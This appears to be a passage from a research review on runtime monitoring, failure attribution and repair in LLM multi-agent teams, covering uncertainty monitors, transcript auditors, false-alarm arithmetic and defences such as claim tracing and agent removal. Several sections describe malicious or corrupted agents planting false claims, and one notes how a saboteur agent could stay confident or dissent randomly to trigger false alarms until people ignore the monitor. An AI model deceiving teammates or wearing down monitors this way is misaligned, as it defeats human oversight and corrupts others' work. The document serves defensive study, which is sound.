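A Bayesian network records which steps depend on which others. *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (Custers and Aslansefat, 2026) uses one to monitor a team of four agents that estimates insurance risks. The agents prepare the data, fit a model, review the work and explain the result, and a central hub passes messages between them. For each agent's output, the monitor averages the logarithms of the token probabilities and converts the average back into a number between 0 and 1. Because a model can give a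 high probability to a fluent but false statement, a calibration step fitted on earlier runs turns this number into an estimated chance that the agent did its job.

The last part of the network is an "AND" gate. If the model, its review and the explanation are all sound, the workflow has a 99% chance of being sound, and otherwise 1%. In one example, certainty was about 80% for most steps but 55% for the whole workflow. The estimate for the whole workflow was 87.1% when the random variation in the agents' wording was set low, and 59.2% at the default setting. Raising the setting further for just the explaining agent lowered the estimate to 42.8%. These figures show how doubt about one agent affects the estimate for the whole workflow, not how often workflows actually failed.

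The harder test was whether the score would fall when something was wrong. Custers and Aslansefat gave the team 20 altered datasets, with problems such as missing values and false labels. The paper calls its scores "uncertainty", but higher values mean more confidence:

| Model | Score on clean data | Score on altered data | Share of alterations the team noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.735 | 0.734 | 45% |
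| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.551 | 0.557 | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.601 | 0.583 | 90% |

The scores hardly changed, and the most confident team detected the fewest problems. With Qwen, the score on the dataset with the most false labels was 0.607, slightly above the average for clean data. The network can combine the agents' uncertainty correctly only if the agents are uncertain when they should be. All three models are small, and Llama 2 is very old.

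### Repetition, slowing and sudden agreement

Some signs of trouble may be visible only in the group's behaviour over time. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared 3,211 failed debates with 500 successful ones, all between open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. Reasoning errors were equally common in both, at 35%, and 91.2% of the successful debates contained some kind of error. But the agents agreed too soon in 71% of the failed debates, compared with 20% of the successful ones, and kept a wrong view of the problem in 60%, compared with 8%.

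A monitor can't use these labels directly, because calling a view of the problem wrong already requires some idea of the answer. Pitre and colleagues therefore trained a warning model on signals an outsider can measure without using the text, including disagreement, changes of answer, switching back and forth, and confidence. On 304 debates, half successful and half not, it predicted whether errors such as premature agreement would appear in the next round. They report very high recall, so it caught nearly all such errors. But recall doesn't measure false alarms, and even a correct prediction often wouldn't justify stopping a debate, because many successful debates also contain errors.

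Quick agreement is a poor warning sign by itself. In Shu's panels, nearly every vote became unanimous after one exchange, whether it was right or wrong. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) studied debates that abandon a correct majority. A gate designed to intervene in such debates never triggered on new ones, although a screen of eight probes could rank model families by risk. The screen could help someone choose a team, but it gives no warning during a run.

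Researchers who study ecosystems and the climate look for slow recovery as a sign of approaching collapse. Suppose a group's disagreement is pushed off its normal level, and a fraction φ of the deviation remains after each round. If random disturbances have variance σ², the deviations settle at a variance of

σ² ÷ (1 − φ²)

The variance of the deviations is 1.3σ² when φ is 0.5 and 5.3σ² when φ is 0.9. So as recovery slows, the deviations become larger and each one is more similar to the one before. *Feedback-Coupled Memory Systems* (2026) derives the same two signs, rising variance and rising correlation between successive rounds, for a mathematical model of agents that coordinate through shared memory.

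Evidence from language model agents is scarce. *Human Values Matter* (2026) simulated communities of agents that live off limited resources. In communities without the value of benevolence, the correlation between successive changes in population was 0.993, higher than in ordinary communities. But this comparison between communities doesn't show that the correlation rose within any of them before it collapsed. *Entropy Collapse* (2025) raises a theoretical objection. It argues that in systems that amplify their own output, diversity can vanish in a single jump, while variance and recovery time look normal until the last moment. A debate of two or three rounds is also too short to estimate a trend, though the method could suit agents that run together for weeks.

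### Faults that raise no alarm

A monitor that looks for doubt will miss an agent that is confidently wrong. In the household task, Lin and colleagues identified the exact step where each run first went wrong. It came about 35% of the way through for Qwen and 20% for Llama, and both models' confidence in it averaged about 85%. A warning raised only once the failure was visible would usually have come too late. The agent later undid the damage in roughly six of ten such runs, but at most one in ten still succeeded, because the repair had used up too many steps.

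A saboteur may show even less uncertainty, because an agent that has already decided to accuse an innocent suspect has no reason to hesitate over the suspect's number. Its token entropy could be close to zero, but Barbi and colleagues didn't test an agent that lied. Stated confidence is even easier to fake, and confidence-weighted voting failed against a single liar. Disagreement before the discussion is harder for a lone saboteur to avoid, because it has to give a different answer to do any harm. If it is the only dissenter among five agents, the entropy of the group's answers rises from 0 to 0.72 bits. However, an honest agent that is right while the others are wrong produces the same increase, and a saboteur could also dissent at random to set off false alarms until people ignore them.

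Many monitors need token probabilities, which the companies behind closed models often withhold. Li and colleagues tested only open models for this reason. One alternative is to ask the same agent several times and compare the answers, but taking five samples at each of 40 steps requires 200 calls to the model, and an agent can't repeat a step that sends an email. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) instead trains a monitor on a web agent's visible behavior. It treats the first serious error that the agent never corrected as the point where a run went wrong. Even when token probabilities are available, they may not be enough to identify failing runs. *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) found that neither token probability nor stated confidence was enough for Qwen3.5-27B on simulated airline and retail tasks.

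Trained monitors also need examples of failure, and in high-stakes work each example may be an expensive accident. Barbi and colleagues used 300 labelled games for each version of the detective game and trained a separate monitor for each model and type of agent. Monitors need examples of success as well. Two weaker models almost never survived in the fishery, so there were too few successful runs to train a monitor.

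## Auditors that read the transcript and name the faulty agent

A monitor that looks for doubt will miss an agent that is confidently wrong, but the agent's mistake is still in the text. An auditor is a model that reads the transcript of a run and looks for the mistake. After a run fails, the auditor can name the agent and the step that caused the failure, which is called failure attribution. It can also read along during the run and raise an alarm when something goes wrong. This is harder because the auditor sees only the messages so far and doesn't know whether the run will fail.

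### Naming the agent and the step

The usual test of failure attribution is Who&When, a benchmark that Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* It contains 184 annotated failures from 127 teams that had to answer questions using web searches, files and code. An algorithm assembled 126 of the teams from GPT-4o agents, and those teams' logs have at most ten steps. The other team is Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents whose logs have up to 130 steps.

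Each failure has one agent labelled as responsible. A mistake is "decisive" if replacing it with a correct action, and adjusting the later actions to match, would have turned the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, the label goes to the earliest. Three experts read the logs and applied this definition. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. They discussed those cases until they agreed, then checked one another's work. The annotation took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure.

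Zhang, Yin and colleagues tried three ways of using GPT-4o as the auditor. It read the whole log at once, or read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. These are the averages over both kinds of team, with and without access to the right answer:

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
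| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |

The study's best-known accuracy figures, 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step, therefore come from different methods. Reading the whole log was the best way to find the agent, but it was worse than guessing for finding the step. On Magentic-One's longest logs, every method's accuracy on the exact step fell to nearly zero.

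A rough location can still help someone debug a team. On Magentic-One's logs, the whole-log method came within five steps of the labelled error 43% of the time. All three methods correctly identified which of Magentic-One's agents made decisive errors most often. A developer with many failed runs could therefore find a persistently weak agent even though the verdicts on individual runs were unreliable.

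### The best results of 2026

Newer models are much better at finding the step. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, prompted several of them directly on Who&When:

| Model | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
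| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 short logs and 28 long ones. One long log therefore changes a score by 3.6 points, so the differences between these models mean little, but the improvement over GPT-4o is too large to be noise.

Trained methods have reached similar accuracy. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) runs the log through Qwen3.5-27B, takes the model's activations at each step, and trains a small network to rank the steps by how likely each is to be the cause, rather than asking a model for a verdict. The top-ranked step was right 45.4% of the time on 124 short logs and 33.3% of the time on 58 logs from Magentic-One. The next best method, in which DeepSeek V4 Flash builds a causal graph of the log, scored 39.8% and 24.1%. On one set of logs from a different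 benchmark, ReCast ranked the right step first 35.7% of the time and in the top five 78.0% of the time, so it may be more useful for giving a person a shortlist than for identifying a single step.

ReCast's accuracy rises to 91.4% on Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark. But the errors in that benchmark are planted, and Jin and colleagues trained the ranking network on other logs from it, whereas for Who&When they had trained the network on a separate collection. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well ReCast would work on natural failures in an unfamiliar team.

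Small models' activations also seem to contain more information about the error than their answers do. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B named the right step in at most 14.3% of the short logs, while a simple classifier applied to its activations found it in 47.6%. But the classifier had the advantage of training on labelled logs from the same benchmark, so it may have learned where in a run the labelled errors tend to fall.

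### When several agents share the blame

Some of the auditors' remaining errors may come from the labels. In the median function example, the run would have succeeded if the coder had handled even-length lists correctly, or if the tester had tried one and sent the function back. Both mistakes are decisive, and the label goes to the coder because it acted first. Yet fixing the tester could prevent more failures, since a better tester would catch other bugs too.

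The definition of a decisive error also leaves a lot to judgement. The imagined correction adjusts every later action too, so a literal reading would blame even a harmless early slip. The experts therefore had to decide which mistakes were severe, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues acknowledge can be subjective. Rerunning the task wouldn't fully settle the matter, because agents behave somewhat randomly. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) rolled failed runs back to an earlier step and let the agent try again without any correction, and 16% of them succeeded.

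*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how far experts disagree when nobody asks them to reach a consensus. Three engineers independently marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure in 289 logs. Of the steps that at least one of them marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and only one marked 56.1%. The engineers sometimes had different ideas of a good strategy. For example, one might expect an agent to search the web first, while another thinks it reasonable to start by writing code.

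These figures probably overstate how much the engineers disagreed about main causes. They could mark as many steps as they liked, so two engineers who agreed on the most serious mistake could still differ on how many minor ones to mark.

In et al. argue that language models looked bad at attribution mainly because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer. They had models rank the steps and compared the rankings with the experts', on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on Magentic-One's logs and 0.79 on short logs, while random rankings scored 0.13 and 0.31. But the one-answer rule can't be the whole explanation, since newer models score far higher than GPT-4o did on Who&When, which still accepts only one answer.

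Sometimes no agent is at fault. Citing MAST, *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that poor coordination and system design can do as much harm as an individual model's error. For example, if the software never sent the tester the specification, an auditor that has to name an agent will blame one that did its job.

### Raising an alarm during the run

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to audit a team of agents during its run. After every turn, the auditor reads the task and all the messages so far, then either lets the run continue or raises an alarm. The alarm gives the step of the decisive error, the responsible agent and a short reason. It can point to a step before the latest one.

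The training data, AFTraj-2K, has about 2,300 runs by teams working on mathematics, programming and general research tasks. The safe runs had to reach the right answer without any invalid tool calls, and a language model had to judge that every turn served its stated goal. For failures that occurred naturally, language models suggested which step was decisive, and others voted on whether it was the earliest mistake that was real, substantial and decisive. The researchers made the other failures from safe runs by replacing one turn with a faulty one and letting the team continue. They discarded runs in which the team recovered.

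Training started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and had two stages. In the first stage, the model saw pairs of transcripts that differed only in whether they included the decisive turn. It learned to continue on the transcript without that turn and raise an alarm on the one with it. In the second stage, it received a reward for correct verdicts. The reward for a correct alarm increased as the named step got closer to the labelled one, and increased further if the model named the right agent.

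The auditor did much better than larger models that were only prompted, when tested on runs it had not been trained on. Exact-step F1 combines the share of decisive errors that an auditor locates at the exact step with the share of its alarms that are at the exact step.

| Auditor | Exact-step F1 | Average distance from the labelled step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | 21.1 | 2.75 |
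| GPT-4.1 | 27.4 | 2.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46.6 | 1.77 |
| AgentForesight-7B | 66.4 | 0.59 |

AgentForesight's lead was smallest on research tasks, where it scored 48.7 against 41.8 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In one task, a search agent returned the town of Horwich instead of Bolton at step 3. AgentForesight identified the right agent but placed the error at step 5. Gemini 3 Flash attributed the error to the manager's plan at step 2, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro flagged no error.

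The average distance of 0.59 steps measures how far the step the auditor named was from the labelled one, in either direction, and only for failures that the auditor detected. It doesn't measure how long after the error the warning came, because an auditor could name the right step several turns late and still score a distance of zero.

AgentForesight also had the best scores on Who&When, with 57.7% for the step and 73.1% for the agent, compared with 38.1% and 66.7% for GPT-4.1. These scores can't be compared with the earlier attribution results, because each auditor's score apparently covers only the runs in which it raised an alarm. The step percentages fit 15 correct out of 26 for AgentForesight and 16 out of 42 for GPT-4.1. If so, GPT-4.1 found the exact step in about as many runs but raised more alarms at the wrong step.

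### How false alarms add up

Most runs of a useful team succeed, so even a fairly accurate auditor can raise more false alarms than true ones. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 runs fail, and that an auditor catches 80% of the failures and wrongly flags 10% of the good runs. It raises 80 true alarms and 90 false ones, so an alarm is right only 47% of the time. In general, if a share π of runs fail, the auditor catches a share r of them, and it flags a share f of good runs, then the probability that an alarm is right is

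πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

If only 10 of the 1,000 runs fail, the same auditor raises 8 true alarms and 99 false ones, so 7% of its alarms are correct.

AgentForesight differed most from the second-place model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in its false alarm rate, which was 2.4% of safe runs compared with 43.2%. The two were closer in locating the exact step of the error, which AgentForesight did in 59.5% of failures and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 54.0%. If 100 of 1,000 runs failed, AgentForesight would locate about 60 errors and interrupt 22 good runs, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro would locate 54 and interrupt 389.

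The rate would probably be higher than 2.4% in ordinary use, because the safe runs in the test had passed such strict filters. Ordinary successes often contain errors, as most of Pitre and colleagues' successful debates did, and an auditor that spots an error can't predict whether the team will later correct it.

Checking at every step makes the problem worse if the error rate applies to each check. An auditor that wrongly flags a good run with probability f at each of n independent checks will flag it at some point with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. These are the results for 900 good runs of 20 steps each:

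| False alarm rate per check | Good runs flagged at least once | Number out of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 791 |
| 1% | 18% | 164 |
| 0.5% | 10% | 86 |

To keep false alarms to 10% of runs, the auditor would need an error rate of about 0.5% per check. Repeated checks also give it more chances to catch a failure, but an alarm that would have sounded even in a good run does not help identify what went wrong.

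Real checks aren't independent, because each one rereads mostly the same text. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two checks that each let 98% of good runs through. If both stop the same good runs, 98% still get through, but if they stop different ones, only 96% do. A developer therefore can't calculate the error rate for the whole run from the error rate of a single check, and has to measure it directly.

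### Monitors tested mainly on single agents

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sets its alarm threshold for the whole run. It takes the highest risk score from each successful run, then chooses a threshold that only about 10% of those runs would have crossed. The threshold therefore already allows for the number of checks in a run. The monitor is a small recurrent network that reads a record of each action and its result. It learns from whether past runs succeeded, so nobody has to label individual steps.

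At this threshold, PrefixGuard caught between 56% and 93% of failures on four benchmarks of web, customer service and command-line tasks. On average, between 15% and 39% of a failed run remained when the alarm sounded, counting missed failures as zero. But Huang and colleagues tested PrefixGuard only on tasks that also appeared in its training data in other runs, so it may partly have recognised which tasks were hard. All the runs came from single agents.

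Ruan and colleagues also studied single agents, with models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters that crafted items in a text game or shopped on a simulated website. They trained simple classifiers on the agents' activations, and these could often predict failure after the first round, when a monitor of visible behaviour was barely better than chance. Stopping the runs predicted to fail reduced the amount of generated text by up to 60.2%, while about 90% of the successful runs were still allowed to finish. A developer who wants 95% confidence that at least 99% of successful runs will be allowed to finish needs more data, specifically 299 successful test runs with no false alarm, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05.

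Dubey's monitor learns what healthy runs look like from the text of each step, the tool calls and, where available, the token probabilities, without needing activations or examples of failure. It raises an alarm when departures from that pattern accumulate, and takes about 0.2 milliseconds per step. Most of the 2,823 runs in the study involve single agents, but Dubey also tested the monitor on the team runs in AFTraj-2K. It ranked failed runs above healthy ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.745. But with a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught only 4.8% of failures, about what random alarms would achieve. In 61% of the failures, the run ended within three steps of the error, so the evidence had little time to accumulate.

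The monitor also needs retraining whenever the agent's model changes. After training on runs by Qwen2.5-7B, it flagged 75% of the healthy runs by Llama-3.1-8B on the same tasks. A team that replaces one agent's model may therefore need a new set of healthy runs before its monitor is useful.

### Auditors with the group's blind spots

If a coder agent wrongly treats Python's `median_high` function as averaging the two middle values, an auditor running on the same model may make the same mistake and approve the code. Indirect evidence supports this worry. The small judges in Laddha and colleagues' study shared nearly all their errors. A study by In and colleagues found that repeated verdicts from one model differed much less than verdicts from different models. Combining one verdict from each of three models also worked better than combining three from the same model. On Magentic-One's logs,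 the best mixture scored 0.50 and the best single model 0.44.

None of this directly tests how sharing a model with the team affects an auditor. In Who&When, GPT-4o audited teams of GPT-4o agents, but Zhang, Yin and colleagues tried other auditors only on the Magentic-One logs. A proper test would give the same transcripts to two equally able auditors, only one of which runs on the team's model.

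A different kind of check may help more than a different model. Dubey compared the monitor with Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge. The judge caught every case where an agent had drifted from its goal but only 18% of the cases where an agent's information had become corrupted, while the monitor caught all of the corrupted cases. Dubey also wrote simple programs that recompute a run's final total from its tool results and check that the agent made every required call. On 120 new runs, these programs caught 93% of the failures and flagged none of the 64 good runs. With so few good runs, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 4.6%.

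The programs' findings also helped repair failed runs. Dubey rolled 55 wrong runs back to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts and told it which check had failed. This recovered 45% of them, compared with 16% for simply trying again, and raised the overall success rate from 52% to 73%. Giving the agent the details of the error as well, often including the correct total, worked no better. But such checks only work on tasks that have a total to recompute and a known list of required calls. And if a tool returns a plausible but wrong number, the total will still match and the run will pass.

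## Quarantine, reset and repair

An alarm limits damage only if something acts on it. Xie and colleagues tested a defence against planted claims with its blocking step switched off. The checks still ran and the teams used almost five times as many tokens, but only 3.1% of runs ended without the planted claim in the final result, hardly more than the 2.2% with no defence. A response can correct or hold back one message, remove an agent, cut an agent's links to the others, or restart the conversation. Larger responses can undo more damage, but they throw away more good work when the alarm is false.

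### Letting agents object, and adding an inspector

Huang and colleagues tested two remedies that check every message without waiting for an alarm. The Challenger adds a passage to each agent's profile that lets the agent question what the others send. Agents in a team usually run on the same model, so a tester could often spot a mistake in the plan, but its original profile covers only testing. The Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts every message, looks for errors and passes on a corrected version.

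They used GPT-3.5 to try both on the 164 programming problems. The table also includes the flat team's scores from *The Resilience of Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024), an earlier version of the same paper.

| Team | Fault | No remedy | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-collaboration (linear) | None | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| | Profile rewritten | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
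| | Messages altered | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |
| Camel (flat) | None | 62.2 | 62.2 | 61.0 | 63.8 |
| | Profile rewritten | 32.5 | 43.5 | 41.8 | 48.7 |
| | Messages altered | 29.3 | 40.2 | 44.2 | 48.6 |

The often-quoted recovery of 96.4% comes from the second row. The rewritten coder lowered the linear team's score by 32.9 points, and the two remedies together restored 31.7 of them. The percentage is the share of the lost score recovered, not the share of errors caught, and it is the best case. In the flat team, the same remedies recovered only 55% of the loss with a rewritten profile and 59% with altered messages, possibly because Camel has two agents, which leaves only one sound agent to object. Self-collaboration's compiler also gives an objecting agent some evidence.

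False corrections did little harm here. In teams without a fault, neither remedy changed the score by more than 1.6 points, or about three problems.

Zhou, Wang and Yang (2025), in *GUARDIAN*, had much less success with the same remedies. They used teams of four debating agents running on GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and corrupted either one agent or some of the messages. Each test had 100 questions and was run three times. Across 18 combinations of model, benchmark and attack, the Challenger scored below ordinary debate in 12 and the Inspector in 9. The worst results were on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. With GPT-4o and one corrupted agent, ordinary debate scored 70.2%, the Challenger 45.2% and the Inspector 38.6%. But on mathematics the Challenger beat ordinary debate in all six combinations, perhaps because agents can check each other's working. Zhou, Wang and Yang tested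 these methods as rivals to their own defence, so they may not have used the best possible prompts for them.

The Inspector was also slow. With GPT-3.5-turbo and corrupted messages, it took 77 seconds per question on MMLU, compared with 29 for ordinary debate, and 130 seconds on mathematics, compared with 40. The Challenger took 26 seconds on MMLU and 56 on mathematics.

### Tracing each claim to its source

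An Inspector rewrites whole messages and does not record where their contents came from. Xie and colleagues' defence works on individual claims. It is software that sits between the agents and does not change their topology.

Suppose an agent writes, "The sales table has 12,000 rows and has moved to the new server." GPT-4o-mini first splits this into two claims. The software keeps a lineage graph, which records every earlier claim, who made it and when, and which other claims support or contradict it. A small language model trained to compare sentences then checks each new claim against the confirmed claims in the graph. It marks a claim green if the confirmed claims imply it, red if they contradict it, and yellow if they do neither. If an earlier step confirmed that the table is still on the old server, the model marks the claim about the move red.

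If a message contains a red claim, the software holds the whole message and sends the claim back to the sender with the evidence against it and an instruction to rewrite. After a fixed number of attempts, the software drops any claim that is still red and lets the rest through. Depending on the operating mode, it lets yellow claims through tagged as uncertain or checks them against a knowledge base with GPT-4o-mini's help. The balanced mode checks only yellow claims from central agents, such as the one that writes the summary.

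Xie and colleagues tested the defence on three frameworks and worded the planted claim as a plain statement, an official instruction or a security warning. For comparison, they had agents review their own messages before sending them.

| Defence | Planted claim absent from the final result | Result also usable | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review themselves | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
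| Tag yellow claims | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Check yellow claims from central agents | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Check all yellow claims | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

A defence can keep a false claim out of the result by preventing the team from finishing, so the second column matters as much as the first. AGrail, a guardrail that judges whole messages, kept the claim out in 79% of runs but left a usable result in only 11%. When the tracing layer raises a false alarm, the team loses some time and perhaps one true claim but keeps the rest of the message.

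The abstract's figure of "at least 89%" is an average for each mode. On LangGraph, when the claim was worded as an official instruction, the mode that checks no yellow claims kept it out in only 58% of runs. Overall, that mode still did nearly as well as the strictest one, so most of the protection must have come from blocking claims that contradict confirmed ones, or from the uncertainty tags. The confirmed record is therefore a weak point, because if a false claim is confirmed first, the software will mark the later correction red and block it.

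### Removing an agent

If one agent keeps producing errors, removing it is simpler than correcting each error. *GUARDIAN* does this without labelled examples of faulty agents. It represents a debate as a graph with one point for each agent in each round and an arrow for each message. A neural network compresses the graph, including a numerical summary of every reply, and then tries to reconstruct it. The agent the network reconstructs worst is the most unusual, and the software leaves it out of all later rounds. It removes at most one agent per round.

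In one example, four agents had to work out how many of 35 marbles were red. They answered 5.95, 8, 6 and 8. *GUARDIAN* removed the first agent, which was malicious. After another round without agreement, it removed the third, which had made a mistake. The remaining two agreed on 8, the right answer. But 8 was the most common answer in the first round, so a simple vote would have found it too.

With GPT-4o and one corrupted agent, *GUARDIAN* scored 81.5% on MMLU and 72.1% on mathematics, compared with 70.2% and 45.2% for ordinary debate. DyLAN, an existing framework with no dedicated defence, scored 80.1% and 70.3%, so most of that gain did not require a detector. *GUARDIAN* also did worse in larger groups. Its mathematics score with GPT-3.5-turbo and no attacker fell from 56.2% with four agents to 45.5% with seven.

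Between 8% and 31% of the agents it removed had done nothing wrong, depending on the benchmark and the type of fault. The earlier voting example shows how much harm such mistakes do. In that example, one agent is always wrong, four are each right 80% of the time, and a coin toss settles ties.

| Action | Accuracy of the majority vote |
|---|---|
| Remove nobody | 81.9% |
| Remove the faulty agent | 89.6% |
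| Remove a healthy agent | 70.4% |

Removing the faulty agent raises accuracy by 7.7 points, while removing a healthy one by mistake lowers it by 11.5. Removal therefore raises accuracy on average only if the removed agent is the faulty one more than 60% of the time. If all five agents are healthy, removing one lowers accuracy from 94.2% to 89.6%.

*GUARDIAN*'s error rates would meet that standard, but it may mistakenly remove the agents the group most needs. The network measures how unusual a reply is, not whether it is wrong, so it may flag an agent that is right when the others share a misconception. In He and colleagues' debates, the lone dissenter was right in about a quarter of two-to-one splits. Removing a correct dissenter also removes the disagreement that might have alerted a person.

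*INFA-Guard* (2026) describes a system called AgentXposed that questions suspected agents using methods from personality psychology and interrogation. It then either steers the agent back to its task or isolates it.

### Cutting an agent's links

An agent can also stay in the team while its messages are blocked. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies a neural network to the graph of messages after every round to estimate the probability that each agent is compromised. The software then cuts the suspect's outgoing links for the next round, but the suspect still receives messages. Unlike *GUARDIAN*, *G-Safeguard* needs labelled attacks as training examples, which came from teams of GPT-4o-mini agents.

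The study measures the share of agents that give malicious or incorrect answers. In star-shaped teams of DeepSeek-V3 agents answering commonsense questions, that share rose from 25% to 74% over three rounds when some agents had instructions to spread misinformation. With the defence, it ended at 29%, so the attack was contained near its starting level but not reversed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which arises because some agents have already adopted the false answer by the time the network identifies its source.

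A detector trained on teams of eight agents also worked in much larger ones. In a team of 80, the share of compromised agents after three rounds fell from 22.8% to 2.2%. Results were less consistent for other attacks. When the attack came through a tool, cutting links left Claude 3.5 Haiku teams worse off in all four topologies (in a chain, for example, 29% instead of 21%).

When an agent's link is cut by mistake, the team loses whatever only that agent knew. This loss was small in most of these tests because the agents were all answering the same question. In a software team arranged as a chain, cutting the planner's outgoing link would leave the coder with no specification. Cutting a link is at least easier to reverse than removing an agent, because the agent has kept up with the conversation and the software can reconnect it.

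Later methods try to repair the problems that remain after cutting links. *PropGuard* (2026), which compares several such defences, describes how *INFA-Guard* distinguishes the original attackers from agents they have converted. *INFA-Guard* replaces the attackers and corrects the converted agents' outputs, so every role in the team remains filled. *SAIGuard* (2026) simulates the state of the group's communication, aiming to act before the damage occurs.

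### When a restart pays

If a false claim has already reached most of the team, the remaining option is to start again. In Barbi and colleagues' detective game, restarting the whole conversation worked much better than having one agent redo its step. Restarting doesn't require identifying the faulty agent, but after a false alarm it discards a run that would have succeeded.

Suppose 60 of 100 runs succeed. A monitor flags 24 of the 40 failures and wrongly flags 9 of the successes. The team restarts all 33 flagged runs, and 60% of the restarts succeed.

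- The 51 successes that the monitor did not flag remain.
- The 33 restarts produce 33 × 0.6 = 19.8 successes.
- The total is 70.8, about 71, for a third more runs.

Restarting 33 randomly chosen runs would gain nothing. On average, the 67 runs left alone would include 40.2 successes, and the restarts would again add 19.8, for a total of 60.

In general, if S runs succeed at first, the monitor flags T failures and F successes, and a restart succeeds with probability r, the final number of successes is

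S − F + r(T + F)

Restarting flagged runs increases the number of successes when r is greater than F/(T + F), the share of flagged runs that would have succeeded anyway. Here that share is 9/33, or 27%. The figure of a third more runs assumes that the alarm comes at the end of a run. An earlier alarm would avoid running the rest of the first attempt.

The calculation also assumes that restarts are independent of the first attempt, so a failed run has the same 60% chance of success as any other when restarted. In practice, some tasks are harder than others, and a restarted run faces the same task. Suppose instead that restarts succeed 30% of the time after a failure and 80% after a success, which still averages 60% over all 100 runs. The flagged runs then yield 24 × 0.3 + 9 × 0.8 = 14.4 successes, bringing the total to 65.4 and halving the gain from restarting. If the task alone determined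 the outcome, restarting would produce no gain.

Data on real restarts come from Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTether*, who tested single agents running on Qwen3.7-max in simulated customer service. They restarted each failed run up to three times. If restarts were independent and every task in a domain were equally hard, the success rate of the first attempts would predict how many runs three restarts should repair:

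| Domain | First attempts that succeeded | Failed runs | Repairs predicted by independence | Repairs by plain restart | Repairs by AgentTether |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 88 of 114 | 26 | 25.7 | 23 | 25 |
| Airline | 36 of 50 | 14 | 13.7 | 8 | 11 |
| Banking | 14 of 97 | 83 | 31.0 | 22 | 49 |

Plain restarts repaired 53 of the 123 failures, compared with about 70 expected if each restart's outcome were independent of the original run's. A developer can restart a sample of failed runs and use their success rate in the formula.

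### Restarting with a diagnosis

AgentTether repaired 85 of the 123 failures by making the next attempt more likely to succeed. In one banking task, an agent had to deposit a $25 check before closing the customer's account. It left out the amount, so the deposit failed and it could not close the account. When the agent diagnosed its own failure, it attributed the problem to the account information and repeated the same faulty call.

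AgentTether divides a failed run into units, each containing the agent's observation, reasoning and action, and the result. It links units that share data or an error, then looks for unusual parts of the resulting graph. A second model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, analyzes those parts to identify the likely cause. The next run begins with short guidance based on that diagnosis, and a memory records which problems earlier attempts fixed.

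Guidance at the start of the new run repaired 60% of the failures, compared with 43% for plain restarts. Telling the agent only the evaluator's verdict on the failed run repaired 39%, and using the agent's own reflection repaired 45%, so neither clearly helped. Almost every agent followed the guidance at first, but half had broken it by the thirteenth tool call. AgentTether therefore also watches the new run and inserts reminders when the agent strays, which raised the repair rate to 69%. Adding reminders repaired 16 tasks that guidance alone had not, but 5 tasks that guidance alone had repaired now failed.

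On banking tasks with GPT-5.4 as the agent, the full method repaired 65% of failures, while plain restarts repaired 17%. The benchmark identified the failed runs in these tests, so no repairs were triggered by false alarms. A deployed system would need a monitor to identify failures, and would sometimes discard a good run because of a false alarm.

### What a repair may not reach

An Inspector that rewrites every message is a single point of failure. If compromised, it can corrupt the whole team, as can a false claim planted at the hub of a star network. An honest Inspector may share the team's blind spots, as an auditor can, or "correct" statements that were right. An Inspector that could object but not rewrite could do less harm, but the team would need a way to settle disputes. The Challenger spreads that power more widely, but it gives a faulty agent permission to attack correct work.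 General suspicion also has a drawback, since honest agents in Berdoz and colleagues' number game agreed less often when a prompt warned them of saboteurs. Software can discard extreme numbers without relying on an agent's judgment, but it has no equally simple rule for text.

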